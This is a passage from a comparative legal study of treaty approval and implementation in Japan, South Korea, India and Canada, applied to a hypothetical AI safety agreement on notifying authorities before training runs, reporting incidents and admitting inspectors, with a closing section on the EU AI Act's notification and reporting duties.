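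The Cabinet can conclude other agreements alone if it can carry them out under existing laws, budgets and approved treaties. Ohira added that this depends on an agreement's content, not its form, so an exchange of notes that requires a new law still has to go to the Diet.

The government cannot avoid a vote on an AI treaty by showing that Japan already complies with it, because the Diet must also approve treaties that require Japan to keep existing legislation in place. Such a treaty might add nothing to what Japanese law already requires, but it would stop the Diet from repealing that law later.

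A politically important agreement needs the Diet's approval only if it is also legally binding and requires ratification. The negotiators decide whether to require ratification. Yamanaka, a member of the Diet, once argued that the guidelines for defence cooperation with the United States needed approval because they helped to set the country's direction. The government's position, given in a Cabinet Legislation Bureau collection of parliamentary answers, is that the guidelines create no rights or duties under international law and do not oblige either government to pass laws or spend money.

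Two weeks after Ohira's statement, another member, Ishino, said that if the Cabinet concluded an agreement alone and the Diet then refused to accept it, the agreement would still have effect internationally (exchange reproduced in Hamamoto 2001). Ishino was probably right. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention lets a state escape a treaty only if its consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule, and a foreign government could hardly be expected to know the limits of categories set out in a minister's statement to a committee.

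### The 30-day rule

Japan's lower house has more power over treaties than the upper house. Article 61 applies the rule that Article 60 sets for the budget to treaties as well. If the upper house rejects a treaty and a joint committee of both houses cannot agree, the lower house's decision becomes the Diet's. The same happens if the upper house takes no final action within 30 days of receiving the treaty, not counting recesses.

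The best-known use of the rule was in 1960, for the revised security treaty with the United States. The lower house approved it just after midnight on 20 May, after police had carried away opposition members who were blocking the Speaker. Huge protests followed and the upper house never voted, but the treaty was approved automatically 30 days later. In 2009 the opposition-controlled upper house rejected an agreement on moving American marines to Guam, but the lower house's approval stood.

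Most votes are much less contentious. On 19 June 2026, Japan's upper house approved agreements with the Philippines, the Netherlands and New Zealand on sharing military supplies, with support from some opposition parties, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Ratifies ACSAs with Philippines, Others* (2026).

The upper house can block ordinary bills more easily than treaties. Under Article 59, the lower house needs two-thirds of the members present to override it, and must wait 60 days, rather than the 30 for treaties, before it can treat the upper house's inaction as a rejection. A Japanese government with only a bare majority in the lower house can therefore win approval for a treaty and still be unable to pass the law that the treaty requires.

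### Changing the law before ratifying

Article 98(2) of Japan's constitution requires the country to observe its treaties faithfully. The provision has been the basis for Japan's monist system since the war, though it sounds like a statement of the obvious, as Ebara (2021) remarks. On the usual view, treaties rank below the constitution and above statutes.

Japanese courts apply a treaty directly only if it is precise enough. In 1993 the Tokyo High Court rejected claims by former prisoners of war whom the Soviet Union had made to work in Siberia, partly because the treaty provisions and customary rules they relied on did not set out their rights clearly enough. Article 31 of the constitution also allows criminal penalties only under procedures established by law. If Japan merely promised in a treaty to punish developers who hid incidents, its courts could not punish anyone on the basis of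 that treaty.

The Japanese government makes sure every necessary law is in place before it ratifies an agreement. Japanese lawyers call this *kanzen tanpo shugi*, roughly the principle of complete implementation. The constitution does not explicitly require it.

Japan followed this practice with the nuclear test ban treaty, which China has never ratified. It amended its nuclear reactor law in June 1997 and ratified the treaty the following month. Under the amendments, described in Fukui (2024), *日本における国際文書の国内実施* (Domestic Implementation of International Instruments in Japan), anyone who causes a nuclear explosion faces up to seven years in prison. Inspectors from the treaty's organisation, accompanied by Japanese officials, may enter land and buildings, take photographs and samples, and measure radiation. These provisions take effect on the day the treaty enters into force for Japan. The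 treaty is still not in force, so they have gone unused for 29 years.

This makes Japanese ratification unusually reliable, because domestic law is ready when the obligation begins. It can also make ratification very slow, as it did for the Budapest Convention (a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime) and the United Nations convention against organised crime.

| Step | Budapest Convention | UN organised crime convention |
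|---|---|---|
| Signature | 23 November 2001 | 12 December 2000 |
| Diet approval | 21 April 2004 | 14 May 2003 |
| Diet passes the remaining law | 17 June 2011 | 15 June 2017 |
| Ratification | 3 July 2012 | 11 July 2017 |

The Diet approved both treaties without much trouble, but the government struggled to pass a criminal offence it proposed in order to comply with the organised crime convention. The convention requires states to punish people who agree to commit a serious crime or take part in a criminal group. Japanese law generally punishes a crime only once someone has at least attempted it, so the government proposed a new conspiracy offence that would have covered more than 600 crimes. Opponents feared that police would use it to watch unions and protest groups. Bills containing the offence lapsed in 2003, 2005 and 2009, each time because the prime minister had dissolved the lower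 house.

The cybercrime provisions were much less controversial, but from 2004 the government had put them in the same bill as the conspiracy offence, so they failed with it. A new government introduced them separately in 2011, and they passed within months. Japan ratified the Budapest Convention a year later, relying on an approval the Diet had given when a different party was in power.

Parliament did not pass the conspiracy offence until 2017. By then the government was presenting it as a measure against terrorism before the Tokyo Olympics. The government had cut the list to 277 crimes, and the bill required at least one member of the group to take a step to prepare the crime. The ruling parties skipped the upper house's committee vote and passed the bill in the full chamber by 165 votes to 70. Japan ratified the convention 26 days later.

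The bar federation had argued throughout that Japan did not need the offence because it already punished preparation for many of the most serious crimes. If that was right, Japan could have joined the convention more than a decade earlier, and the delay came partly from how strictly officials read it, as well as from the practice of passing the necessary laws before joining.

### Japan and the Council of Europe AI Convention

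Japan signed the AI Convention on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in France, according to the Council of Europe. Japan has not ratified it, and the Cabinet does not appear to have submitted it to the Diet.

The Diet would have to vote on the convention, because it obliges its parties to keep adequate laws in place even where they need no new ones. This is a bigger step than Japan's other AI diplomacy has required. Technology Governance Policy Research Unit's *International Collaboration in AI Governance*, a University of Tokyo policy brief, discusses the convention alongside the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies set up after its 2023 summit in Japan to bring different regulatory systems closer together. That process produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct, which the government could agree to without asking the Diet.

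It is less clear whether Japan would need new law. It may need less because the convention usually requires parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, which allows them to rely on existing ones, and because each party can choose how to cover private companies. Japan has not yet made that choice, and the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists no Japanese declaration. But officials would have to show how Japanese law meets each article, and the 2025 AI Promotion Act relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. The requirements for remedies and independent oversight look hardest to meet.

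### South Korea's list

South Korea's constitution is more explicit. Article 73 gives the President the power to conclude and ratify treaties. Article 60(1) requires the consent of the National Assembly, a single chamber of 300 members, for seven kinds:

- treaties on mutual assistance or security;
- treaties on important international organisations;
- treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation;
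- treaties that restrict sovereignty;
- peace treaties;
- treaties that place a significant financial burden on the state or the people;
- treaties that involve legislative matters.

Consent needs a majority of the members present, and more than half of all members must attend. For other treaties, the President needs only a discussion in the State Council, South Korea's cabinet. Minor agreements that carry out an existing treaty have an even shorter route, and the Foreign Ministry can publish them as a notice. The ministry explains this route in *알기쉬운 조약업무* (Treaty Work Made Easy, 2023), its guide for officials.

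Words such as "important" and "significant" leave the government some discretion. The criteria are uncertain enough that the Korea Legislation Research Institute published a study of them by Jung and Cho (2019), mainly about customs and trade agreements. An agreement's title does not determine whether it needs the Assembly's consent. In 1999 the Constitutional Court held that the agreement on the status of American troops in South Korea needed consent because it dealt with foreign forces, cost the state money and involved legislative matters, even though its name makes it look like an agreement the executive could conclude alone.

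Once the President has ratified and promulgated a treaty, Article 6(1) gives it "the same effect as the domestic laws". South Korea is therefore monist too, but its treaties do not rank above statutes. Most scholars give a treaty the rank of a statute if the Assembly consented to it, and the rank of a presidential decree if it did not.

South Korean courts have applied some treaties directly. In 1986 the Supreme Court used the Warsaw Convention on air transport in place of the Civil Code because the convention was the more specific law. In 2005 it struck down a provincial ordinance that favoured local produce in school meals because it broke a world trade rule against discriminating between domestic and imported goods.

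South Korean courts have been less willing to enforce general promises between states. Sohn Jong-kyu, a union leader, was convicted for supporting a strike at another company. In 1995 a UN committee found that his conviction violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant requires states to provide an effective remedy, so Sohn sued for compensation. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that the covenant gave individuals no separate right to sue and that any claim had to rest on Korean statutes. In 2009 it also refused to let a Chinese tile maker challenge anti-dumping duties under a World Trade Organization agreement, because it read the agreement as a matter between governments.

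If a treaty conflicts with a later statute of the same rank, a South Korean court will normally apply the statute, unless the treaty is the more specific rule. If the court applies the statute, South Korea would still be in breach of the treaty under international law.

### The $350 billion memorandum

Article 60(1) applies only to treaties, so a government can avoid a vote by making an agreement that is not legally binding. South Korea's parties argued through the winter of 2025–26 about whether the government had done so properly.

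On 14 November 2025 South Korea signed a memorandum of understanding on investing $350 billion in American industries (Reuters, *South Korea, US sign MOU on $350 bln strategic investment, Seoul says*, 2025). Of this, $150 billion was for shipbuilding. According to an unofficial Korean translation of the memorandum, the rest could go to fields such as semiconductors, AI and quantum computing, and the American president would choose the projects. In return, the United States would cut tariffs on Korean goods from 25 to 15 per cent.

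On 30 October, Jeong Cheong-rae, the leader of the ruling Democratic Party, promised to take the deal through parliamentary ratification immediately (Asia Business Daily, 2025). A week later, the prime minister told the Assembly's budget committee that the agreement took the form of a memorandum and did not need ratification (Asia Business Daily, *Prime Minister Kim*).

The main opposition People Power Party relied on the clause about financial burdens. The party's Park Dae-chul argued that, whatever the document was called, the Assembly was the only place to ask voters how to spend the sum of about 510 trillion won. Finance minister Koo Yun-cheol pointed to Article 25 of the memorandum, under which it creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Clash Over Tariff Negotiation Ratification at Finance Committee* reports both arguments.

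The government had the better legal case. In 2008 the Constitutional Court held that a joint statement with the United States on the role of American forces was not a treaty and needed no consent, because it created no legal rights or duties. It reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about a 2015 agreement with Japan on women whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery. One of its reasons was that the government had not followed the constitutional procedure for treaties. This reasoning favors governments, because they can cite their own decision to skip the procedure as evidence that it was not required.

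The ruling party also argued that a vote would hurt South Korea. The United States had changed its tariffs by executive order, so if the Assembly ratified the deal, "only Korea ends up being legally bound", the party's Kim Hyun-jung said in The Korea Times' *Seoul says US tariff agreement already in force without legislative passage* (2026). The argument is legally weak because a parliamentary vote does not turn a non-binding memorandum into a treaty. It makes more sense politically, because a government would find it harder to renegotiate terms that the Assembly had endorsed.

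The opposition replied that the memorandum might bind only South Korea anyway, because the United States was far more powerful, according to Asia Business Daily. Events in January gave this some support. On 26 January 2026 President Trump said that tariffs would go back up to 25 per cent because the Assembly had not approved the deal. Seoul answered, correctly, that the memorandum tied the tariff cut only to introducing a bill, which the ruling party had done on 26 November, but the threat remained. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure*, the memorandum is not a legal treaty, and the United States enforces it by threatening tariffs.

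Although the government chose a memorandum, it still needed the Assembly to pass a statute creating an investment fund and a corporation to run it. The ruling party accepted this, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fundamentally Different from Treaties and Laws*. The bill stalled for about 70 days while the opposition demanded ratification, and the two sides began to cooperate only after the tariff threat. It passed on 12 March 2026, 106 days after its introduction, according to Korea Economic Institute's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act* (2026). The vote was 226 to 8, with 8 abstentions.

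The Assembly gained some control over the money. The government must get an Assembly committee's consent before making an investment that makes little commercial sense but serves national security or supply chains, according to JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries following Trump* (2026). But members never voted on the terms of the memorandum, such as who chooses the projects.

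Japan had done the same two months earlier. Its *Memorandum of Understanding* with the United States provides for $550 billion of Japanese investment, and the Diet did not vote on it. Asia Business Daily reports that Korean ruling-party lawmakers cited this in their own defence. The form mattered in Japan too, because under Ohira's categories a binding promise of that size would have needed Diet approval if it went beyond the spending already authorised.

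### The specimen agreement in Tokyo and Seoul

The specimen agreement would be a binding treaty, so both parliaments would have to vote on it.

| Question | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Who ratifies? | Cabinet | President |
| Why is a vote necessary? | Japan would need new laws | It involves legislative matters and probably restricts sovereignty |
| What majority is enough? | A majority in the lower house, if the upper house objects or does not act | A majority of the members present |
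| Must new laws come before ratification? | Yes, by firm practice | The constitution does not require it, but it is usual |
| What if a later statute conflicts? | The treaty ranks higher | Courts would normally apply the statute |

In Japan, approving the treaty would be easier than passing the laws needed to carry it out. The AI Promotion Act does not penalise a developer who fails to notify the government or report an incident, so both duties would need a new statute. Inspectors would also need statutory powers, which could be modelled on the 1997 amendments to the reactor law. The government could write these powers into law early and have them begin on the day the agreement enters into force, so that Japanese developers would not have to admit inspectors before their foreign competitors did.

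Splitting the legislation would help less than it did with cybercrime. In 2011 the government could separate the cybercrime provisions from the conspiracy offence because different treaties required them, but the specimen agreement is a single treaty. If the Diet quickly passed a bill on notification and reporting but fought for years over inspections, companies would have the new reporting duties while Japan still had not ratified. Negotiators who want Japan to join early could put inspections in a separate protocol.

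South Korea could move faster. Its AI Basic Act already places some safety duties on the developers of the largest models, but not all the ones the specimen agreement requires. The Assembly could consent to the agreement and pass the missing provisions on the same day, as it did in November 2011, when it approved a free trade agreement with the United States and 14 bills to implement it. In another case it changed the law first, amending the trade union law in December 2020 and consenting to three international labour conventions two months later.

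The President could legally ratify the agreement with only the Assembly's consent and leave the legislation for later. The agreement would then have the rank of a statute, but after Sohn's case a court would be unlikely to read promises between governments as imposing enforceable duties on companies. Korean officials might then have no power to make a data centre's owner let inspectors in.

Treaties rank differently in the two countries, which would matter if a later law conflicted with the agreement. If the agreement set a compute threshold and parliament then passed a law with a threshold ten times higher, a South Korean court would probably apply the new law. In Japan the treaty would prevail in principle, but a court still could not fine a developer who had followed the new law, because no law would set a penalty for doing so.

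Raising or lowering the threshold by agreement would be simpler. If the original statute let a ministry set the figure, the Japanese Cabinet could probably accept a new one without the Diet's approval, because it could make the change under existing law. Under Ohira's 1974 undertaking, the Cabinet would report the change to the Foreign Affairs Committee afterwards if it was important. South Korea could probably publish the change as a Foreign Ministry notice.

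Either government could avoid a parliamentary vote on the agreement itself by persuading the other governments to sign a memorandum instead. It would still need legislation to place duties on developers, just as South Korea needed a statute to create its investment fund. If parliament rejected that legislation, the other governments would have no legal claim.

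## India and Canada: the cabinet ratifies without a parliamentary vote

In India and Canada, the cabinet decides whether to sign and ratify a treaty, without a vote in parliament. Neither parliament has even the legal power to object that Britain's has. Both countries are dualist, so parliament must still pass any new law that a treaty requires. Both are federations, but only India's federal parliament can legislate on any subject to carry out a treaty.

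### Where the Indian cabinet gets its power

India's constitution has no article on ratification, so the cabinet's power to ratify comes from two other articles read together. Article 246 gives Parliament the sole right to legislate on a list of subjects that includes entering into and implementing treaties. Article 73 extends the federal government's executive power to every subject on which Parliament can legislate. Parliament could pass a law on how India makes treaties, but it never has, so the cabinet acts without statutory conditions.

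Article 51(c) of India's constitution requires the state to try to foster respect for international law and treaty obligations. Courts cannot enforce this article on its own because it is one of the constitution's "directive principles".

The leading case on the limits of the cabinet's power is the Supreme Court of India's *Maganbhai Ishwarbhai Patel vs Union Of India And Anr* (1969). India and Pakistan fought in 1965 over the Rann of Kutch, a marsh between them, and then agreed to accept a tribunal's decision on the border. When the tribunal awarded Pakistan part of the marsh in 1968, several Indians asked the Court to stop the government from handing it over without Parliament's approval. In their favor, the Court had advised in 1960 that India could cede territory only by amending its constitution. But the judges found that nobody had ever fixed this stretch of the border, so India was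 not ceding territory and the government could carry out the award by exchanging letters with Pakistan.

Justice Shah wrote in a separate opinion that the executive can bind India internationally without legislation, but needs a law if a treaty restricts the rights of citizens or others, or modifies Indian law. Lawyers now quote this rule, and the Supreme Court adopted it in its summary of the law in 2023.

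The specimen agreement would need an Act under Justice Shah's rule, because its duties restrict what companies may do. India could ratify the agreement before passing the Act. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996 and passed the implementing statute in 2000.

### What Indian courts do with a treaty

When a statute is ambiguous, Indian judges prefer the reading that fits India's treaties, but they apply a clear statute even if it breaches a treaty.

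The Supreme Court went much further in Vishaka, a 1997 case that followed the gang rape of a social worker in Rajasthan. India had no law on sexual harassment at work, but in 1993 it had ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women. The Court used that convention, along with Article 51(c), to interpret the constitution's guarantees of equality and dignity. It then issued binding guidelines that required public and private employers to set up complaints committees. The guidelines remained in force until Parliament passed a statute in 2013.

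An AI treaty could conceivably fill a gap in the same way, but the Court in Vishaka was enforcing constitutional rights and used the treaty to work out what they required. That reasoning might help someone who had suffered discrimination by an AI system. A court would find it much harder to base a duty to notify officials of a training run on a constitutional right.

Parliament created a quicker route in advance for tax treaties. Section 90 of the Income Tax Act 1961 let the government bring a treaty into effect by publishing a notification, after which the treaty prevailed over inconsistent provisions of the Act. The Income-tax Act 2025, which replaced the 1961 Act on 1 April 2026, keeps this power.

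The Supreme Court of India considered the limits of that route in *Assessing Officer Circle (International Taxation) 2(2)(2) New Delhi v. Nestle SA* (2023). India had promised the Netherlands, France and Switzerland that their residents would benefit if it later gave better tax terms to another member of the OECD. It then agreed on better terms with Slovenia, Lithuania and Colombia, which joined the OECD some years later. Dutch companies claimed a dividend tax rate of 5 per cent instead of 10, and the Delhi High Court agreed that the lower rate applied automatically. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the new benefit needed its own notification even though India had already notified the original treaties.

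A similar clause in an Indian AI statute would work well for the specimen agreement's compute threshold. Parliament would enact the duties once, and the government could then notify each new figure. After the Nestlé judgment, a threshold that changed automatically under the treaty would probably not bind Indian developers until the government had notified the change.

### Article 253 and the states

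India's constitution reserves some subjects for the states, including police, hospitals and land. Article 253 lets Parliament legislate on these subjects without the states' consent to implement a treaty. This reversed the pre-independence rule in the Government of India Act 1935, under which a treaty alone did not let the federal legislature make laws for a province unless the province's governor consented.

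Article 253 also covers decisions made at international conferences, even if they are not treaties. India's 1981 air pollution statute cites decisions from the 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm, whose declaration was not binding. Parliament could therefore probably rely on an AI summit declaration to pass a law on a subject normally reserved to the states, provided the declaration was specific enough to implement.

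Some Indian states see treaties as a way for the central government to take over their powers. In the 1990s, several objected that the government had joined the World Trade Organization, whose rules affect agriculture, a state subject, without their agreement. The complaint has some force, because the cabinet can extend Parliament's power to state subjects by agreeing to a treaty, which neither Parliament nor the states have to approve first.

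### The 2008 nuclear agreement

Members of Parliament do have one strong means of control, since they can remove the government. They nearly did so over the civil nuclear agreement with the United States.

In 2005 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's government agreed to place India's civilian reactors under international inspection in return for access to foreign nuclear fuel and technology. The communist parties, whose roughly 60 members helped keep Singh in office, objected to closer ties with the United States. They withdrew their support in July 2008, when the government went ahead with the inspection agreement. Singh then asked the lower house, the Lok Sabha, for a vote of confidence. On 22 July the government won by 275 votes to 256, after three opposition members waved bundles of banknotes in the chamber and said the money was a bribe.

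The motion concerned confidence in the government and had no legal effect on the agreement. But a defeat would have forced Singh to resign, and the next government might well have dropped the deal. India's Parliament never voted on the agreement itself, although the United States Congress had done so before the two countries signed it on 10 October.

Parliament had more influence over the law that followed. Before building reactors in India, foreign suppliers wanted to know who would pay for a nuclear accident, so the government introduced a liability bill. The government needed opposition votes in the upper house, and the public was angry about the light sentences a court had given in June 2010 over the 1984 Bhopal gas leak. The government agreed to triple the cap on a plant operator's liability, and Parliament let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. World Nuclear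 News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* describes this right as out of line with international practice and a barrier to investment. Fifteen years later, no American company had built a reactor under the agreement.

In December 2025, Parliament replaced the 2010 liability law with the SHANTI Act, which also opens nuclear power to private companies. A minister introduced the bill on 15 December, both houses had passed it by 18 December, and the President assented on 20 December, according to Oak and Budhwar's *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* (2026).

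Lawyers disagree on whether the SHANTI Act is in force. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* gives 21 December 2025 as the date it took effect, but the Indian law firm Fox Mandal writes that the government has not yet brought its provisions into force. Fox Mandal is probably right, because it wrote after the government published draft rules for consultation in August 2026 (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026). Opponents have also challenged the Act in the Supreme Court. They argue that it exempts suppliers from all liability and caps even the largest operator's liability at 30 billion rupees (a little over $300 million), far below the cost of the damage from Chernobyl or Fukushima.

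### Attempts to give India's Parliament a vote

In December 1996 the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, debated a private member's bill under which no treaty would take effect until Parliament had ratified it (Rajya Sabha, 1996). Defenders of the cabinet's power cited remarks by Chief Justice Hidayatullah, who wrote the main judgment in Maganbhai, but a supporter of the bill replied that the remarks had to be read in context. The house returned to the subject in 2009 and 2010, when Brinda Karat, a communist member, proposed a resolution to strengthen Parliament's role in treaty-making (part of the debate is in Rajya Sabha, *Private Members' Resolutions*, 2010). In 2010 the Punchhi Commission, an official commission on relations between Delhi and the states, recommended a statute on treaty-making, but Parliament has not passed one.

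Ranjan, a law professor at O.P. Jindal Global University, has revived the argument over India's recent trade agreements, which he says Parliament barely scrutinises. Parliament could change this without a constitutional amendment, because the constitution already lets it legislate on entering into treaties.

The government has preferred internal rules. When a member of the Rajya Sabha asked about creating a department of international law, Kiren Rijiju, then law minister, said there were no plans for one and pointed to procedures that the Ministry of External Affairs had revised in April 2018. Under these procedures, the Ministry of External Affairs oversees all treaty-making, while the ministry responsible for the subject drafts the treaty, consults and negotiates. The procedures may well prevent careless drafting, but they give Parliament no role in approval.

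### Canada's 21 sitting days

Canada's cabinet makes treaties under the royal prerogative, as Britain's does. Cabinet approves a treaty before signature and later authorises the foreign minister to ratify it (Library of Parliament, 2008).

Since January 2008 the government has also had a policy of showing treaties to the House of Commons before ratifying them. Under the Government of Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament*, the foreign minister tables the signed text with a memorandum that explains the main obligations and whether they concern provincial subjects. The government then waits at least 21 sitting days. If the treaty needs no new law, it can ratify at the end of that period. If it does need one, the steps are:

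1. the government waits 21 sitting days before introducing the bill;
2. Parliament passes the bill;
3. the cabinet authorises ratification.

Canada's formal procedure is stricter than India's practice because Canada does not ratify until its law is ready. It can also be slower than the British procedure, in which the 21 days can run while a bill is before Parliament.

During the waiting period, opposition parties can use one of their allotted days to debate the treaty and vote on it. The result does not bind the government, which only undertakes to consider the concerns raised. Ministers can also ask the Prime Minister for an exemption if ratification is urgent or if delay would seriously harm the national interest, in which case they tell the House after ratifying. Treaty-making became more predictable in the policy's first five years, but members did not debate treaties any more than before.

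The policy's main weakness is that it has no legal force. In 2014 an opposition member complained that a budget bill included a tax agreement with the United States that the government had not tabled beforehand. The member argued that tabling had become part of the House's own practice, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *The Daily Program / Routine Proceedings*. The Speaker decided that the policy belonged to the government and that the Chair had no authority to enforce it, and the bill became law. In 2016 the government introduced the bill for CETA, the trade agreement with the EU, one day after signing the agreement. In a debate (openparliament.ca, 2016), a member complained that the policy required the government to wait until 5 December, but that bill also became law.

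A bill to put the policy into statute was defeated in the House at second reading on 28 January 2026, according to openparliament.ca's *Bill C-228*. Mario Simard of the Bloc Québécois, a party that promotes Quebec's interests, had proposed it. The bill would have made tabling and the 21-day wait compulsory, and required the government to seek the House's non-binding advice before ratifying a major treaty.

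Simard called Canada's Parliament a rubber stamp, partly because bills to implement trade agreements usually change tariffs, so votes on them become confidence votes. Members who reject such a bill may cause an election, which in Simard's account puts pressure on them to accept the treaty. In India, by contrast, a confidence vote gave members their only say on the nuclear agreement.

Mona Fortier, speaking for the government, answered that the constitution gives the elected government the power to make treaties, and that tabling and consultation already make the process transparent. Another government member asked Simard to name a treaty that most members had opposed, and Simard did not name one. This is a reasonable point against the bill, but a limited one, because the House has rarely voted on a treaty itself.

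### The Labour Conventions case

In 1935 Canada ratified three international conventions on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages. The federal parliament passed three statutes to implement them, although the provinces normally regulated these matters. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, decided the resulting dispute in *The Attorney General of Canada v The Attorney General of Ontario* (1937).

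Lord Atkin held that the federal cabinet could make the treaties, but only the legislature responsible for the subject could pass the laws to perform them. Employment contracts fell under "property and civil rights", a provincial power, so all three statutes were invalid and the federal parliament could not carry out what Canada had promised other countries.

The Supreme Court of India quoted the first half of this reasoning with approval in Maganbhai, but the second half does not apply in India because of Article 253. If India and Canada both ratified a treaty on AI in hospitals, India's Parliament could pass a single law for the whole country, while Canada would need its provinces to make most of the rules. This can take decades. Canada ratified a 1973 convention on the minimum working age only in 2016, with the provinces' support.

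Canada's Supreme Court has never overruled the case, although critics have asked it to. Strom and Finkle (1993), in *Treaty Implementation*, wanted Canada to follow Australia, whose federal parliament can implement treaties on almost any subject. Struthers replied in the same journal that the Australian law was itself divisive and unsettled, and that the Canadian federal parliament's existing powers over trade and national matters were enough. The best argument for keeping the rule is that without it, the federal cabinet could take over any provincial subject by finding a foreign government willing to sign a treaty on it. Quebec would be very unlikely to accept that risk, although India did.

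Quebec's legislature has more say over treaties than the federal Parliament does. According to Simard, the province's National Assembly must approve important international commitments before Quebec can ratify an agreement or make an order accepting one.

### Which AI duties the provinces could claim

No Canadian court has decided which level of government may regulate frontier AI. Based on existing cases, the specimen agreement's duties might be divided as follows.

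| Duty | Why a province could claim it | Federal power that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Notify before a large training run | It regulates a business within the province | National concern, or criminal law |
| Report serious incidents | Many would happen in hospitals, schools and workplaces | Criminal law, for the gravest incidents |
| Admit inspectors | They would enter private property | Control over works that Parliament declares to be of national importance, and defence for military sites |
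| License exports | It has little basis for a claim | International trade |

The national concern power lets the federal parliament regulate a distinct matter that the provinces could not handle effectively on their own. In 1988 the Supreme Court used it, by four votes to three, to uphold a federal ban on dumping waste at sea, including in provincial waters. Canada had passed the ban to implement a treaty, but the majority relied on the nature of marine pollution. In 2021 the Court used the same power to uphold minimum national carbon prices, accepting that one province's refusal to act could seriously harm the others.

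That reasoning fits the notification duty quite well. If Alberta did not require notifications, developers could train their largest models there, and any resulting danger would extend beyond the province. A general duty to report AI incidents would be harder to defend, because a province can deal with local problems such as a hospital's faulty scheduling system. The federal law would therefore probably have to cover only the most dangerous models.

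The main alternative is Parliament's power over criminal law, under which the Court upheld federal controls on toxic substances in 1997 by five votes to four. Parliament could similarly prohibit training a model above the threshold without giving notice and set a penalty, as long as its real purpose was to prevent a public danger and not simply to regulate an industry.

Section 92(10)(c) of the Constitution Act, 1867 lets the federal parliament declare a local work to be "for the general advantage of Canada" and so bring it under federal control. Parliament has done this for railways, grain elevators and nuclear facilities. Large data centres are physical works too, so it could probably bring them under federal control for inspections without the provinces' consent. The provinces would resent this, and a federal government might prefer to negotiate with the few that host such sites.

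### Canada and the Council of Europe AI Convention

Canada signed the Council of Europe AI Convention on 11 February 2025. As of October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed no Canadian ratification and no declaration on how Canada would apply the convention to private companies. Canada's government does not appear to have tabled the text in the House of Commons, so the waiting period of 21 sitting days has probably not begun.

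The Labour Conventions case is a bigger obstacle to this convention than to most of the specimen agreement, because the convention applies in full to public authorities and the provinces run most of Canada's hospitals, schools and welfare offices. The federal government could require its own departments to explain an AI system's decisions and hear complaints, but it could not impose the same rules on a school board in Manitoba.

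Article 33 of the convention lets a federal state reserve the right to take on obligations only as far as its division of powers permits, provided that the convention still applies to its central government. Canada could therefore ratify before all the provinces had acted. The other parties would then have a weaker claim against Canada if a province never acted.

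## Making AI developers notify and report

The specimen agreement would require developers to tell their government before a large training run and to report serious incidents by a deadline. The EU already requires something close to both. South Korea requires related safety measures from developers of very large models, and China has filing and reporting rules written for other purposes. Japan, the United Kingdom, India and Canada would each need a new statute.

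### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as amended to 27 July 2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. The developer can argue in the notice that its model is an exception. If the developer sends no notice, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk.

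This notice will often arrive before training ends, but not always before it begins. Developers plan training and set aside computing power well in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). But if a company in Paris decides on 1 March to train a model above the threshold and starts on 5 March, it can lawfully notify the Commission on 15 March, ten days into the run. The specimen agreement would not allow this.

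Research models are a bigger gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, so their developers may not have to give notice. The EU would have to amend the Act to close either gap.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report relevant information about incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the 2026 changes, shows that the article sets no specific number of days. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice must set up processes to track, document and report incidents throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,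 five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. A single 72-hour deadline in the specimen agreement would be stricter than the code for everything except critical infrastructure, and the EU would need to amend the Act to bind developers who had not signed the code.

The 2026 amendments did not weaken any of this. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that they give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems but do not suspend the duties on general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that they also give the AI Office sole responsibility for products that a developer builds on its own model. That should make incidents easier to investigate, because one office can examine both a chatbot and the model behind it.

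Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, but in an urgent case it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

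In practice, the AI Office prefers to talk to developers before fining them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice", with fines for cases where dialogue is not enough. This seems sensible for an office of its size. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office has 145 staff, including 34 on the compliance team and 38 on the safety team (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. The drawback is that other parties to a treaty could not easily tell a productive dialogue from a failure to enforce.

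### South Korea's AI Basic Act

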